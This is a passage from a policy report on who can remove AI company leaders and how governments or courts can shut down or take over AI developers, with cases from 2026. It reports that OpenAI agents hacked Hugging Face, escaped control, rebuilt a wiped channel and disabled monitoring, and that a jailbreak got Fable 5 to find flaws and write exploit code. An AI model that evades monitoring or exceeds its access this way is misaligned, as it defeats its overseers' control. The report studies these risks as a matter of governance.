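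Microsoft's offer mattered so much because it made the staff's threat to resign easy to carry out. Ordinarily, 700 people who resigned together would face months without pay. OpenAI's staff could have continued much the same work for an employer that already had the computers and extensive rights to OpenAI's technology. The board would have kept the legal entity and its models, but hardly anyone would have been left to run them.

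The letter is poor evidence that the board was wrong about Altman. Employees had been expecting to sell shares in a deal that valued OpenAI at about $86 billion, and his dismissal put the sale in doubt. They also had to judge the dispute without knowing its details, which the board had withheld. The crisis also didn't show what happens when a dismissed leader keeps control by force or by withholding passwords, because Altman gave up his post at once and used lawful pressure to get it back.

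A board that wanted its decision to remove the chief executive to last would need, before voting, a successor who had agreed to stay, a statement of reasons ready for staff, and an understanding with the cloud provider. These preparations take time and involve more people, which gives the chief executive more chances to find out.

### Who can dismiss whom now

In October 2025, OpenAI's business became a public benefit corporation, a company that must weigh a stated public purpose against its shareholders' interests. *Could the United States Seize Anthropic at a Discount?* (Porcaro, 2026) notes that the non-profit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, holds 26 per cent of the stock but appoints the entire board. The company's board can dismiss Altman, and if it refuses to, the Foundation can replace its directors. But at the time of the restructuring, almost the same people, including Altman,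 sat on both boards, so the Foundation's board had little reason to overrule the company's.

Under the agreement that the attorneys general of California and Delaware negotiated, the Foundation's safety and security committee, whose members do not run the business, can require safety measures, up to halting the release of a model. But the danger in July came from a model that OpenAI never meant to release. The terms may also change. One critic told Fortune (2026) that it wouldn't surprise him if OpenAI asked the attorneys general to modify the agreement so that it could sell shares to the public at a good price.

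Anthropic divides control between a trust and its founders, according to the *Form S-1* (2026) it filed on 26 October to sell shares to the public. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees have no financial stake in the company, elects and removes a majority of the directors through a special share. Another share, held by a company belonging to seven co-founders, carries 50.1 per cent of the votes on general matters, including the election of the remaining directors. Neither share gives its holder any claim on profits. Porcaro argues that separating control from profits in this way could let a government seize control without buying the whole company.

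Any four of Anthropic's seven founders can decide how to vote their share, according to Protos' *Anthropic IPO Live*. If they can't form a majority, its votes are split in the same proportions as those of the public's shares. The share disappears after 90 days with fewer than three founders still at the company (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*).

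The trust cannot itself dismiss Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive. It would need directors willing to dismiss him, and would have to replace its current directors if they were unwilling. The founders could not stop this with their special share, which elects only a minority of the board. But the trust's own power is not secure. *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023), written by lawyers involved in the trust's design and published by the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, describes a safeguard that lets stockholders act against the trustees by a large majority. The required majority would grow over time. Under the new structure, employees other than the founders also receive shares that vote on certain limited matters. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reads the filing as allowing founders and employees together to overrule the trust.

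He also thinks the trust looks like a good governance body but not an AI safety body. Its four current members are the head of a global health charity, the head of a security think tank, a former chair of the Federal Reserve and a scientist who studies the expansion of the universe. One seat is empty. The members may be good judges of a leader's honesty, but they would depend on others to tell them whether a model was out of control. Those others include the founders, who serve as chief scientist, chief architect and chief compute officer, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO*. If the founders sided with a dismissed Amodei, the trust would have much the same problem as OpenAI's board had in 2023.

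Mark Zuckerberg, the founder and chief executive of Meta, owns about 13 per cent of its stock but controls 61 per cent of the votes. His board has the formal power to dismiss him, but he can then elect a new board that reinstates him.

| Company | Who could remove the chief executive | Who could block or reverse it |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | The company's board, which the OpenAI Foundation appoints | The Foundation, by replacing directors; in practice also staff and major partners, as in 2023 |
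| Anthropic | The board, most of which the Long-Term Benefit Trust elects | The trust, by replacing its directors; on Mowshowitz's reading, founders and employees together; in practice also the founders who run research and computing |
| Meta | The board, formally | Zuckerberg, with his majority of the votes |

Meta is the hardest of the three to correct from inside if its chief executive is the problem. Zuckerberg's position is also the clearest, so a regulator at least knows whom to deal with.

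### Staff, auditors and committees

Employees can refuse to carry out an order even when they have no vote. The 2023 letter showed how powerful refusal is when nearly everyone joins, but it also reversed a lawful decision. Refusal protects whomever the staff supports, which may be a chief executive who has lost his title or a board trying to stop him.

One person's refusal has far less effect. Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September 2026 and accused the leading laboratories of "gambling with our lives". His colleague Evan Hubinger stayed, and put the chance that AI kills all humans within a decade above 10 per cent. Both got public attention, but neither stopped a training run. Refusal will also become less effective if AI systems take over more of the research, as Forethought fears, because a company that needs fewer people can keep operating after losing more of them.

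Reporting a danger is easier for an employee than refusing to work. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, protects staff at large AI developers who deal with the gravest safety risks. Their employer may not punish them for reporting a serious danger to the state attorney general, federal authorities or certain people inside the company. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal reporting channel. The law does not list private safety organisations as protected recipients, so staff who take their concerns to one, as the researchers who left OpenAI in early autumn 2026 allegedly did, may have no protection under it even if they are right.

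On 29 September 2026, President Trump signed a White House accord with Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI that calls for companies to build their own checks. It covers internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee, as the Associated Press reported in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development* (2026). The accord is voluntary, so a company that ignores it breaks no law. Trump promised to appoint someone to oversee it and on 4 October named Jay Clayton to lead a "Super Intelligence Force".

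Some companies already had parts of this. Earlier in September, Anthropic and OpenAI had each promised outside evaluators permanent access like that of an employee. Anthropic's board has a safety and risk committee, whose members are the chief executive of the drug company Novartis and a former White House official, according to KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*. These commitments make the accord more concrete, but they don't specify who chooses the auditor, who can dismiss it, what it may see or whether it may publish, and those terms determine whether an auditor matters. Rosenbacke and colleagues observe that at most laboratories an outsider can ask, warn or publish but cannot stop anything.

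A board committee has a similar weakness, because it is only as independent as the board that appoints it. At Meta, Zuckerberg can replace the committee's members by replacing directors. At Anthropic, the trust could protect a committee that became unpopular with management, so the same promise in the accord means more there than at Meta.

### How far to rely on the company

No one else can act as fast as the company. OpenAI restricted its research clusters before any state had asked it to preserve records. No outsider could have known which of OpenAI's thousands of runs to stop. Anthropic found its own break-ins by searching transcripts that only it held. An outsider who had to learn the system first would probably have stopped too much or too little.

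But this knowledge has limits. Brockman admits in *The Defender's Window* that OpenAI underestimated its models' ability to hack real systems. According to a United Nations scientific panel cited by Rosenbacke and colleagues, OpenAI rebuilt the service its agents had misused and wiped their message board, but the agents built a new board within days of the tests restarting. The September escape came about a month after OpenAI announced its stronger safeguards.

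Financial commitments make it even harder for a company to pause its own development. Mowshowitz puts Anthropic's commitments to buy computing power at roughly $800 billion, and a long pause would leave it paying for chips while rivals caught up. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) reports that in February 2026 Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause development whenever its safeguards were inadequate, and would now pause only if it had a significant lead over competitors. Mowshowitz also takes the company's share filing to mean that it won't slow down by itself.

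The people meant to check management can also come to depend on it. They get their information from it, often owe it their seats, and may share its belief that the company must stay ahead. Management can also influence the rules meant to constrain the company. OpenAI sets the thresholds in its own Preparedness Framework, and it was rewriting the framework just as its models approached the critical thresholds, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). The rewrite may well make the rules stricter, since OpenAI added safeguards at the same time.

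These problems affect the decision to restart more than the decision to stop. In the first hours, the company's speed matters most, and an unnecessary pause does relatively little harm. When the company wants to resume, someone else has time to check the repairs, and the company loses money each day it waits. It would make sense to let the company stop its systems without outside approval but require an outsider's agreement before it restarts them. OpenAI resumed training on 1 October by its own decision.

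## Can a government order the systems limited or shut down?

A government can limit or shut down a company's AI systems only if a law gives it that power. OpenAI could restart its training in October because no American law required it to get permission. In June 2026 the United States used an export law because Congress had never passed a law for AI emergencies. The European Union has a law written for AI models, but it sets no timetable for emergencies. Members of Congress and California officials have drafted emergency powers that are not yet in force.

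### The order against Fable 5

On 9 June 2026, Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which share one underlying model. Fable has strong safeguards and was open to the public, while Mythos has fewer safeguards and went to a small group of partners who use it to defend computer networks. Within days, researchers at Amazon found a jailbreak (a way of prompting a model past its safeguards) that got Fable to point out software flaws and, in one case, write code showing how to exploit one.

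According to *June 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and Lennett, 2026), Amazon's chief executive reportedly took the finding to the Treasury Secretary. Senior officials then asked Anthropic to withdraw both models voluntarily. Dario Amodei refused, arguing that a narrow jailbreak did not justify taking the models away from everyone.

The order arrived on Friday 12 June at 5:21 pm, Washington time. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), it suspended access to both models for all foreign nationals, inside or outside the United States, including Anthropic's foreign employees. The letter cited national security but did not detail the concern. Spencer Fane's *When the Models Move Faster Than the Rules* (2026), a law firm's review of the summer, says Anthropic had roughly 90 minutes to comply, as does an article on Mondaq.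 Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) says only that the order took effect immediately. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for all customers and kept its other models running.

The government did not publish the letter at the time, but an official confirmed that the Commerce Department had sent it, according to Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026). Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* inferred that the department had relied on the Export Control Reform Act of 2018. The act lets the department privately tell a company that it needs a licence for an activity that may contribute to weapons of mass destruction. Spencer Fane later identified the letter as one of these notices, known as "is informed" letters. The department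 had often sent them to chip exporters, but never one with such broad effects. American export law also treats giving controlled technology to a foreigner inside the country as an export, so the order could cover a foreign engineer in San Francisco.

A company has few ways to fight such an order. The 2018 act exempts decisions made under it from the statute that people normally use to challenge federal agencies in court. That mostly leaves claims that an order violates the Constitution or exceeds the department's powers. Anthropic chose to negotiate, but Legion LegalTech, a customer with developers in Canada, sued the government.

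Little public evidence supports the order. Anthropic says that several less capable models could find the same flaws, and that every model it tested could write the same exploit code. More than 80 cybersecurity executives signed an open letter calling the threat overstated. Anthropic had an interest in finding the threat overstated, but the government published nothing that would let outsiders check its assessment.

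The government's conditions for lifting the order changed during the negotiations. At first, White House officials told WIRED that Anthropic would have to guarantee that nobody could bypass the safeguards on any of its most advanced models. Security experts thought this might be impossible. Anthropic instead trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests and answers. It blocks Amazon's technique in over 99 per cent of cases, but it also blocks harmless coding requests more often. On 26 June the department let about 100 vetted American companies, agencies and laboratories use Mythos again. It lifted the remaining controls on 30 June, and Fable returned the next day.

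In exchange, Anthropic promised the government early access to future models and their safeguards, quick warnings about serious jailbreaks, and computing power for joint research. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote that officials had worked to ensure Fable's "alignment" with American interests, according to Fortune (2026). In his letter to Anthropic, he warned that the controls could return if circumstances changed or the company broke its promises. Spencer Fane notes that the letter set no criteria for bringing them back.

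The government was concerned about misuse by outsiders. Anthropic controlled both models throughout, so the case shows how strong the power is but is little evidence of how it would work in a loss of control. By its terms, the order restricted foreigners' access and left Anthropic's American staff free to run the models internally. A similar order against OpenAI in July might not have stopped the agents that attacked Hugging Face.

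But it may have made later requests more persuasive. At the end of June the White House asked OpenAI to limit its new GPT-5.6 models to vetted organisations. OpenAI had not planned to do this, but it agreed.

### The AI Kill Switch Act

AI companies had no legal duty to keep a way of shutting off their models when Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced the *AI Kill Switch Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026) on 23 July, according to *Lawmakers push for AI 'kill switch' after OpenAI models go rogue* (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, 2026). Two days earlier, OpenAI had admitted that its agents had attacked Hugging Face. But the bill's text is dated 13 July, so it was written before that admission.

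The bill covers a company that runs an AI system developed with more than $100 million worth of computing power, offers it to outsiders through an online service, and earned at least $500 million from it in the previous calendar year. A laboratory that sells nothing is exempt, no matter how capable its models are, and so is a company in its first year of sales. The Secretary of Homeland Security would act through the director of CISA, the federal cybersecurity agency, and could revise these definitions every year.

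Covered companies would have to be able to stop a model from processing requests, cut off its users, suspend particular accounts and shut the model down. The Secretary could order such steps after consulting the Secretary of Commerce and the Director of National Intelligence, and after determining that one of these incidents had occurred outside structured testing:

- a system sabotaged or interfered with a lawful instruction to shut it down;
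- a system did something its developer or operator did not intend, and this killed at least 10 people or caused at least $100 million in economic damage;
- a system hid its abilities, intentions or actions from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism;
- a system pursued a goal its developer or operator did not intend, for instance by changing its own safety restrictions or gaining unauthorised access to its own weights.

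Only the trigger about deaths and damage requires actual harm. Read literally, the bill would let the Secretary act against a coding agent that hid a failed test from its monitor.

The order must be proportionate to the nature and immediacy of the incident. Lieu (2026), in *AI is already too powerful*, describes this as "restrict first, shut down only when nothing less will do", but the legislative text is weaker. It mentions slowing a model, disabling one capability and returning to an earlier version only as measures the Secretary must consider when writing the rules. If the rules don't require companies to prepare these milder measures, a full shutdown may be the only measure ready in an emergency.

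A company that receives an order must preserve the model's weights and activity records as soon as practicable. It must also warn users as far as it can and confirm that it has carried out the order. Keeping the weights preserves evidence and makes the shutdown reversible, but somebody could steal the saved weights of a dangerous model. Officials would verify compliance through audits, data from the systems or on-site inspections. The Secretary would have to report the incident and the order to Congress.

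The company has 48 hours to ask the Secretary to reconsider, and the order stays in force meanwhile. If the Secretary does not answer within five days, the request fails. The company can also petition the federal appeals court in Washington within 60 days of the order. No clause specifies when an order ends, so a company that has fixed the problem would depend on the Secretary or the court to lift the order.

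Lieu argues for the bill using both the Fable order and the July attack on Hugging Face, but neither clearly fits the bill's triggers. The Amazon researchers' jailbreak harmed nobody, and Fable had not resisted a shutdown or pursued its own goal. Anadolu Agency points out that the Hugging Face attack began during an evaluation, and the triggers generally exclude structured testing. OpenAI could have used that exclusion to contest an order, and the department could have replied that the agents were no longer in a test once they attacked another company's servers. Congress could avoid this dispute by ending the exclusion as soon as a system leaves its test environment.

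The bill must still pass committee and both chambers, then go to the president. In August, Lieu said he wanted it passed within the year. The current Congress ends on 3 January 2027, and any bill it has not passed by then has to start again in the next Congress, where Democrats will control both chambers.

*November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) describes several other efforts in Congress that month. House members from both parties, with Moran among the chairs, formed a caucus that plans to assess the causes of AI incidents and advise Congress on its response, but the caucus cannot order a company to do anything. Lori Trahan, a Democrat, was reworking her FRONTIER Act to expand incident reporting and override only less strict state laws. A business group, the Leadership Now Project, called for government authority to halt the deployment of catastrophically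 risky models.

### California's proposal

California Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 in 2024, partly because he feared it would hold back innovation. The bill would have required the largest developers to have a kill switch. In 2025 he signed a compromise bill, SB 53. A July 2025 analysis by the California State Assembly described SB 53's shutdown provision as only a disclosure requirement.

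After the summer's break-ins, Newsom asked for new recommendations, CalMatters reported in *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans*. In his September order, he asked whether a kill switch was technically feasible and whether outsiders could continually verify that it worked, according to Asianet Newsable's *California Governor Gavin Newsom Moves To Push Independent Oversight*. The state's Government Operations Agency produced the resulting report, *AI Safety in 2026 and Beyond*, in consultation with the emergency services office and four outside experts. Newsom presented it on 18 November, according to Random Lengths News.

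Under a California proposal described in UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models*, state officials could order a company to halt a model if they had compelling evidence of an imminent catastrophic threat or a serious risk of losing human control. The order would take effect at once, but the company could challenge it and ask a court to suspend it temporarily. Officials would have to use the least restrictive measure that removes the threat and withdraw the order once the imminent danger had passed. The emergency services office would then investigate and update its guidance. According to CalMatters, the power is meant for companies that refuse to contain their systems themselves.

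California could therefore act before a disaster, whereas the federal bill requires an incident to have happened first. Acting early is an advantage if a system is likely to spread, but it requires officials to predict what the system will do, and they are more likely to be wrong about that than about what it has already done.

The report also recommends requiring developers to demonstrate that they can shut their models down and to report critical incidents within 48 hours instead of 15 days. Licensed auditors would test the models and give regulators their unredacted findings, and the state might assign the auditors itself so that companies could not choose them. The recommendations have no legal force unless the legislature adopts them. The legislature returns on 7 December, and Governor-elect Xavier Becerra has promised to move quickly to put "real shutdown authority into law".

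### Europe and China

Under Article 93 of the AI Act, the European Commission can have the developer of a general-purpose model correct a breach, reduce a systemic risk, or restrict, withdraw or recall the model. This power took effect on 2 August 2026. Withdrawal stops further supply, while a recall also applies to customers who already have the model. The Commission can fine a developer that fails to comply up to 3 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

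The Commission can begin with a formal dialogue. If the developer offers to reduce a systemic risk, the Commission can make the offer binding and close the case. Anthropic's June settlement was similar, except that no statute provided for it. The Commission can also evaluate a model itself and get access to do so. It can order a developer to reduce a systemic risk only if such an evaluation has raised "serious and substantiated concern". The clause on withdrawal and recall does not repeat this condition, although those measures are harsher. The Commission must still find them necessary and appropriate, and the developer can go to the EU's courts.

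These powers concern models on the European market. They would work against a model that companies across Europe were using, but the developer could obey a withdrawal and still run the same model on its own American servers. The research model behind the July attack had no customers for a withdrawal to cut off.

Chinese officials are extending the country's general emergency system to AI. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (Zhang, Kodama and colleagues, 2026) describes the four phases in China's Emergency Response Law: prevention and preparedness, monitoring and early warning, response and rescue, and recovery and reconstruction. A national plan from February 2025 lists AI security incidents alongside earthquakes and infectious diseases. In September 2025 a national standards committee issued guidance applying the four phases to generative AI services, with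 four levels of severity.

Zhang and colleagues propose that regulators require developers to test for catastrophic risks and maintain a frontier safety policy, which commits the developer in advance to specific safety measures if a model reaches a dangerous level of ability. They place these requirements in the first two phases, before a disaster, and compare them to building codes that require fire-resistant construction, rather than to fire escapes. The requirements could reduce the need for shutdown orders, but governments would still need the power to issue them.

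China's 2023 interim rules on generative AI services allow the authorities to suspend a service if its provider refuses to correct a violation or the case is serious. But the rules apply to services offered to the public, so they would probably not cover a model that a company used only internally.

| Power | Status | Trigger | Who decides | Speed | Court review | End of the order |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
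| US export controls, as used in June 2026 | Law in force | National security concern about foreign access | Commerce Department | Immediate; reportedly 90 minutes to comply | Narrow; mainly constitutional claims or excess of powers | When the department withdraws it |
| AI Kill Switch Act | Proposal | A listed incident that has already occurred | Secretary of Homeland Security | As soon as practicable | Federal appeals court; the company must petition within 60 days | No rule |
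| California report | Proposal | Compelling evidence of imminent catastrophe or serious risk of losing human control | State officials | Immediate | Company can seek a temporary suspension | When the imminent danger has passed |
| EU AI Act | Law in force | Breach of duties or systemic risk | European Commission | No emergency deadline | EU courts | No fixed end; binding commitments can close a case |
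| China's interim rules | Law in force | Serious violation, or refusal to correct one | Chinese regulators | At once in serious cases, otherwise after a deadline to correct | Ordinary administrative law | No fixed end |
| Safety policies for China (Zhang and colleagues) | Proposal | Model reaches a dangerous level of ability | Developer, under a policy regulators require | Set in advance | Not applicable, as the developer acts first | When the promised safeguards are in place |

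### Orders that depend on the company

The government's order in June worked because Anthropic obeyed it. Anthropic had refused a request hours or days earlier, but it complied with the formal order at once while publicly disagreeing with it. Spencer Fane attributes its compliance to the threat of criminal penalties. Homeland Security would also depend on companies to comply, since the federal bill gives it no direct access to their servers. Someone who has seized a laboratory illegally has much less to lose by defying the state than a listed company with customers, lawyers and foreign staff, so officials might have to cut the power or the network instead.

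Fines alone may not make even an ordinary company comply. The federal bill allows fines of up to $20 million for each day that a company defies an order. At that rate, a company with annual revenue of $500 million, the minimum for the bill to apply, would lose a year's revenue in 25 days. A company with annual revenue of $50 billion takes in about $137 million a day, so it could pay the fine and keep most of its revenue. The European maximum for the larger company would be $1.5 billion, equal to 75 days of the maximum American fine. The federal bill also lets the Attorney General sue for a court order, which would probably matter more to the larger company than the fine.

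A willing company may also be unable to do exactly what an order requires. Anthropic could not switch Fable off for foreigners alone, so it responded to an order aimed at them by switching the model off for everyone. In July OpenAI wanted to shut down the models behind the attack but overlooked a saved version for six days. If a system had copied itself to machines elsewhere, its developer could comply fully with an order without stopping the system.

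Regulators could discover some of these problems in advance by making companies practise shutdowns. The federal bill requires companies to be able to shut their systems down, but not to rehearse doing so unless the Secretary adds that requirement by rule. It also excuses a violation caused by a technical defect if the company fixes the defect within 30 days of discovering it. A company whose kill switch failed in an emergency could therefore escape the fine by repairing it a month later. California's requirement to demonstrate a shutdown is better on this point, especially if an independent auditor chooses when the test happens.

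Officials also have to learn of an incident before they can order anything. The federal bill gives companies 15 days to report one, but OpenAI's agents were on the internet for only five days before the attack ended. California's proposed 48-hour limit would be more useful, but reporting deadlines normally run from when the company becomes aware of the incident, and OpenAI became aware of this one a week after the attack ended.

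A shutdown can be expensive when other people's services depend on the system. Legion claimed that losing Fable and Mythos did its Canadian developers "immediate, irreparable, and existential" harm. Fable had been on sale for only three days, and Anthropic's older models still worked, so most customers could probably manage. It would be much harder to do without a model that had been running hospitals or payment systems for years. In the earlier invented example, a $2 billion pause was worthwhile once the probability of a loss of control passed 4 per cent. If dependent services raised the cost to $10 billion, the threshold would rise to 20 per cent, and officials would need much stronger evidence before ordering the pause.

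The federal bill directs the Secretary to consider disruption to critical infrastructure and the use of backup systems when writing the shutdown rules. Spencer Fane advises customers to make their own preparations by testing replacements and agreeing in their contracts who pays during a suspension. These preparations also protect the public, because a government can more readily shut down a model whose customers have alternatives.

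None of these orders can recall a model whose weights anyone can download. A government can tell the developer to stop distributing it and cloud companies to stop hosting it, but people will still have copies on their own computers. The federal bill has the Secretary consider how a company releases its weights, but it doesn't explain how a shutdown would work once the weights are public. When Lieu pressed for the bill in August, he spoke of "advanced closed-weight models" (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, 2026). The bill would be most effective for those models, but open models may catch up with today's closed ones.

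Using a shutdown power badly could increase the number of models that a government can't shut down. Five senators warned the administration in August that its unpredictable restrictions were giving customers more reason to adopt open-weight models from China. A foreign company that loses access to an American model without notice might well prefer one that nobody can switch off.

### Could officials abuse the power?

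A government could use vague emergency powers to punish a company it dislikes, and Anthropic had reason to worry about this. In February 2026, after a dispute over Anthropic's limits on autonomous weapons and domestic surveillance, President Trump told federal agencies to stop using the company's technology, and the Defense Department labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk. Harris and Cho write in *US Federal Government And Anthropic* that Anthropic sued, and that one court permanently blocked a key designation because it violated the constitution and proper procedure, but an appeals court let another stand. When the June order singled out the same company, some people suspected retaliation. No published evidence proves this, but the government's secrecy made the suspicion hard to dispel.

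Amodei wants governments to have the power to block dangerous models. His company objected in June that such a process should be "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts". The senators asked for much the same in their August letter: the standard for restricting a model, the legal authority, the agency in charge and a way for companies to challenge the decision.

Lieu answers that the federal government will intervene anyway and, without a law, will have to improvise. The June order supports this claim. His bill at least lists the triggers, requires proportionate action and a report to Congress, and lets a court review any order issued under it. But he does not discuss what would happen if a Secretary used the broadest triggers against a political opponent. The Secretary must consult two other senior officials, but they also serve the president and cannot veto the order.

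Lieu also compares his kill switch with the Food and Drug Administration's power to order contaminated food off the shelves. The comparison is fair, but the food law has more safeguards than his bill. The agency must first give the company a chance to recall the product itself. If it then orders the company to stop distribution, it must offer a hearing within two days, and it must cancel or change the order if the grounds for it no longer hold. Congress could copy these rules almost unchanged. In an AI emergency, the company might have to be given minutes instead of days to act voluntarily, but the hearing could take place after the shutdown.

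California's version places more limits on the power. Officials need compelling evidence, must use the least restrictive measure, and must end it once the imminent danger has passed. The right to ask a judge to suspend an order temporarily is probably the strongest protection, because a company does not have to persuade the officials who issued the order. But a judge who knows little about AI might lift the restrictions on a dangerous system within days.

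In either case the judge will need technical advice from someone independent of both the government and the company. In June, Anthropic and the Commerce Department both relied on CAISI, the government's testing centre, to assess the new safeguards. By November the centre had a new name, no permanent leader and a budget of $10 million a year. Officials had asked its staff to report informally to the White House, according to *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (Associated Press, 2026). A company that suspects the White House of acting against it for political reasons is unlikely to trust the centre's findings.

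## Can a court or the state put someone else in charge?

American courts and regulators have replaced the managers of banks, a prison health service and the country's two largest mortgage companies. Congress has passed no law for replacing the managers of an AI developer whose systems are out of control. Anyone trying to do so would have to adapt powers meant for something else. California is suing OpenAI under two general laws of this kind, though it has not asked for new management.

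### California v. OpenAI

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, filed suit in San Francisco on 16 November 2026 against the OpenAI Foundation and the company it controls. He alleges that OpenAI broke the state's Unfair Competition Law, which forbids unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices, by misleading the public about the safety of its testing and letting its agents enter other people's systems without permission. He also alleges a public nuisance, meaning harm to a whole community or a considerable number of people. According to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures Following* (2026), the state argues that the potential harm from unsafe testing outweighs the testing's social value.

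The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* calls the Hugging Face attack "entirely foreseeable" on the grounds that OpenAI tested models it knew to be dangerous in a flawed environment. The state also cites later disclosures, including OpenAI's report in early October that agents it used internally had been able to suppress monitoring alerts and disable monitoring, according to Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026).

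The nuisance claim is probably the harder one to win. The July attack mainly hit one company, so the state has to argue that similar failures could harm many people. American courts also disagree about how broadly nuisance law applies. California's courts held former makers of lead paint responsible for removing it from homes, but in 2021 Oklahoma's highest court threw out a $465 million judgment against Johnson & Johnson over opioids. The unfair competition claim depends less on forecasts, because a judge can compare what OpenAI said about its testing with what it did.

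The state says in its complaint that OpenAI admitted to the attorney general's office more than 80 losses of control during testing. That is more than OpenAI has disclosed publicly and more than outside researchers have found, according to NPR's *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks*. The company reported these cases itself, and IBTimes UK cautions that they are not 80 confirmed cyberattacks, as some may have been minor deviations. The state also says OpenAI refused to give details of all of them, and that it answered subpoenas with public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages to outsiders.

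OpenAI's spokesman, Drew Pusateri, replied that the suit singles out one company for a problem that every major laboratory has identified. He denied stonewalling and said OpenAI had briefed the attorney general's office several times and had found no other incident as severe as the Hugging Face attack (Myrow, 2026, *California sues OpenAI over AI agents hacking a software platform*). The lawsuit could resolve that dispute even if the state loses, because each side must hand over evidence before trial. Myrow notes that the public may learn little if the parties settle first.

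The state wants injunctions, the return of money gained through unfair competition, the surrender of profits from the alleged misconduct, and penalties of $2,500 per violation from each defendant. If a court counted 80 violations by each of two defendants, the penalties would total $400,000. But courts can count far more violations than that. In 2020, a California judge found more than 270,000 in Johnson & Johnson's marketing of pelvic implants and fined the company $344 million. An appeals court later cut the fine to $302 million.

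An injunction is a court order to do something or stop doing it. The one California seeks would make OpenAI set up monitoring systems and secure test environments, according to Engadget's *California sues OpenAI after that Hugging Face rogue hacking incident* (2026). It would constrain OpenAI's leaders, but they would keep their posts and continue to decide what to train. Press accounts of the requested relief mention neither a monitor nor a receiver. But the Unfair Competition Law expressly lets a judge appoint a receiver where necessary to prevent an unfair practice, so if OpenAI disobeyed an injunction, the state could ask for one without a new law. As of late November, no court had ruled on either claim.

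Other plaintiffs want stricter constraints. In September, Florida asked a judge to bar OpenAI from developing new models without outside oversight, and that motion is pending, according to Hindustan Times' *Nonprofit groups sue OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta and SpaceX's AI division*. Eight states that sued in October want to stop OpenAI from developing self-improving models unless it can ensure they are aligned with human values. On 12 November, a group of non-profits asked a San Francisco court to halt development of the most advanced models at five companies. All of these orders would leave the current controllers in place.

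### From a court order to public ownership

| Measure | Who decides | What they must establish | What the old controller keeps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Injunction | A judge | A breach of the law, or a likely one, and a need for the order | Every decision the order does not cover |
| Monitor | A judge, usually after a settlement | Often just the company's consent | All decisions, under observation |
| Receiver | A judge, or a regulator in the case of a bank | That milder orders have failed or would fail; for a bank, insolvency or unsafe condition | Ownership, but no say in management |
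| Conservatorship | A public authority named in a statute | One of the grounds in the statute, which may include the board's consent | Shares without control, and a hope of getting the firm back |
| Public ownership | Congress, or officials it has authorised | A public use and just compensation | The compensation |

A state can get an injunction fairly quickly. California's Supreme Court held in 1983 that if a government seeks a temporary injunction that a statute provides for, and shows that it will probably win, judges should presume that the harm to the public outweighs the harm to the defendant. The defendant can rebut this by showing that it would suffer grave or irreparable harm. OpenAI could try to show such harm if the order stopped its training, but it could hardly do so if the order only required better monitoring.

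Enforcing an injunction is harder, because a judge can punish only the breaches that are discovered. A monitor is an outsider who checks and reports on compliance but has no power to run the company. The closest precedent for AI is probably the technical committee in the US government's antitrust case against Microsoft. Under the 2002 judgment, the government and Microsoft each chose one software expert, and those two chose a third. Microsoft paid them and gave them access to its source code, records and staff. A monitor at an AI company would need similar access to training runs, agents' logs and internal models.

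The judgment also barred the committee's members from testifying and barred anyone from using its findings as evidence in enforcement proceedings. A court that wanted an effective monitor for an AI company would have to omit those clauses. It would also need a rule for emergencies, which can develop quickly. In July, OpenAI's agents took less than 13 hours to gain wide control of Hugging Face's machines. The court could require the company to pause an activity as soon as the monitor objected. The company could then ask the judge for permission to resume.

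A company cannot dismiss a monitor whose report it dislikes, so it has less freedom under a monitor than with the outside auditor described in the White House accord. But a monitor is of limited use if the company's leaders are the problem, because they can keep making bad decisions and explain them to the judge months later.

### When a judge appoints the manager

A receiver takes over from the managers, so appointing one counts as removal. Judges consider this drastic and usually want evidence that ordinary orders have not worked. They can require a lot of evidence, as they did with California's prison health service.

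Prisoners sued California in 2001 over their medical care. The state agreed to improve it in 2002, but in 2005 Judge Thelton Henderson found that a prisoner was still dying needlessly every six to seven days. The state did not dispute this. Henderson decided to put a receiver in charge and in 2006 appointed Robert Sillen, who had run a county hospital system. Sillen took over the prison chief's powers over medical care, including hiring, dismissal and budgets, while the state continued to run the rest of the prisons. He could also ask the judge to suspend state laws that hindered his work, and did so to raise the pay of doctors and nurses.

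The receiver for medical care could not fix overcrowding. The prisons held almost twice as many people as they were designed for, and the receiver could not release anyone. In 2011 the US Supreme Court upheld a separate order to reduce the prison population. The receivership began returning medical care to the state in 2015, one prison at a time. A decade later the state had taken back medical care at most of the prisons, but the receivership still existed.

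The case is a useful model for a court dealing with an AI developer in one respect, because Henderson replaced only the managers of the function that was failing. A judge could put a receiver in charge of a developer's testing and internal deployment and leave its sales, finances and published models to the existing managers. But the boundary would be hard to draw, because product teams use the same computers and often the same models as the researchers. A receiver who stopped a risky training run would also be deciding the company's future products.

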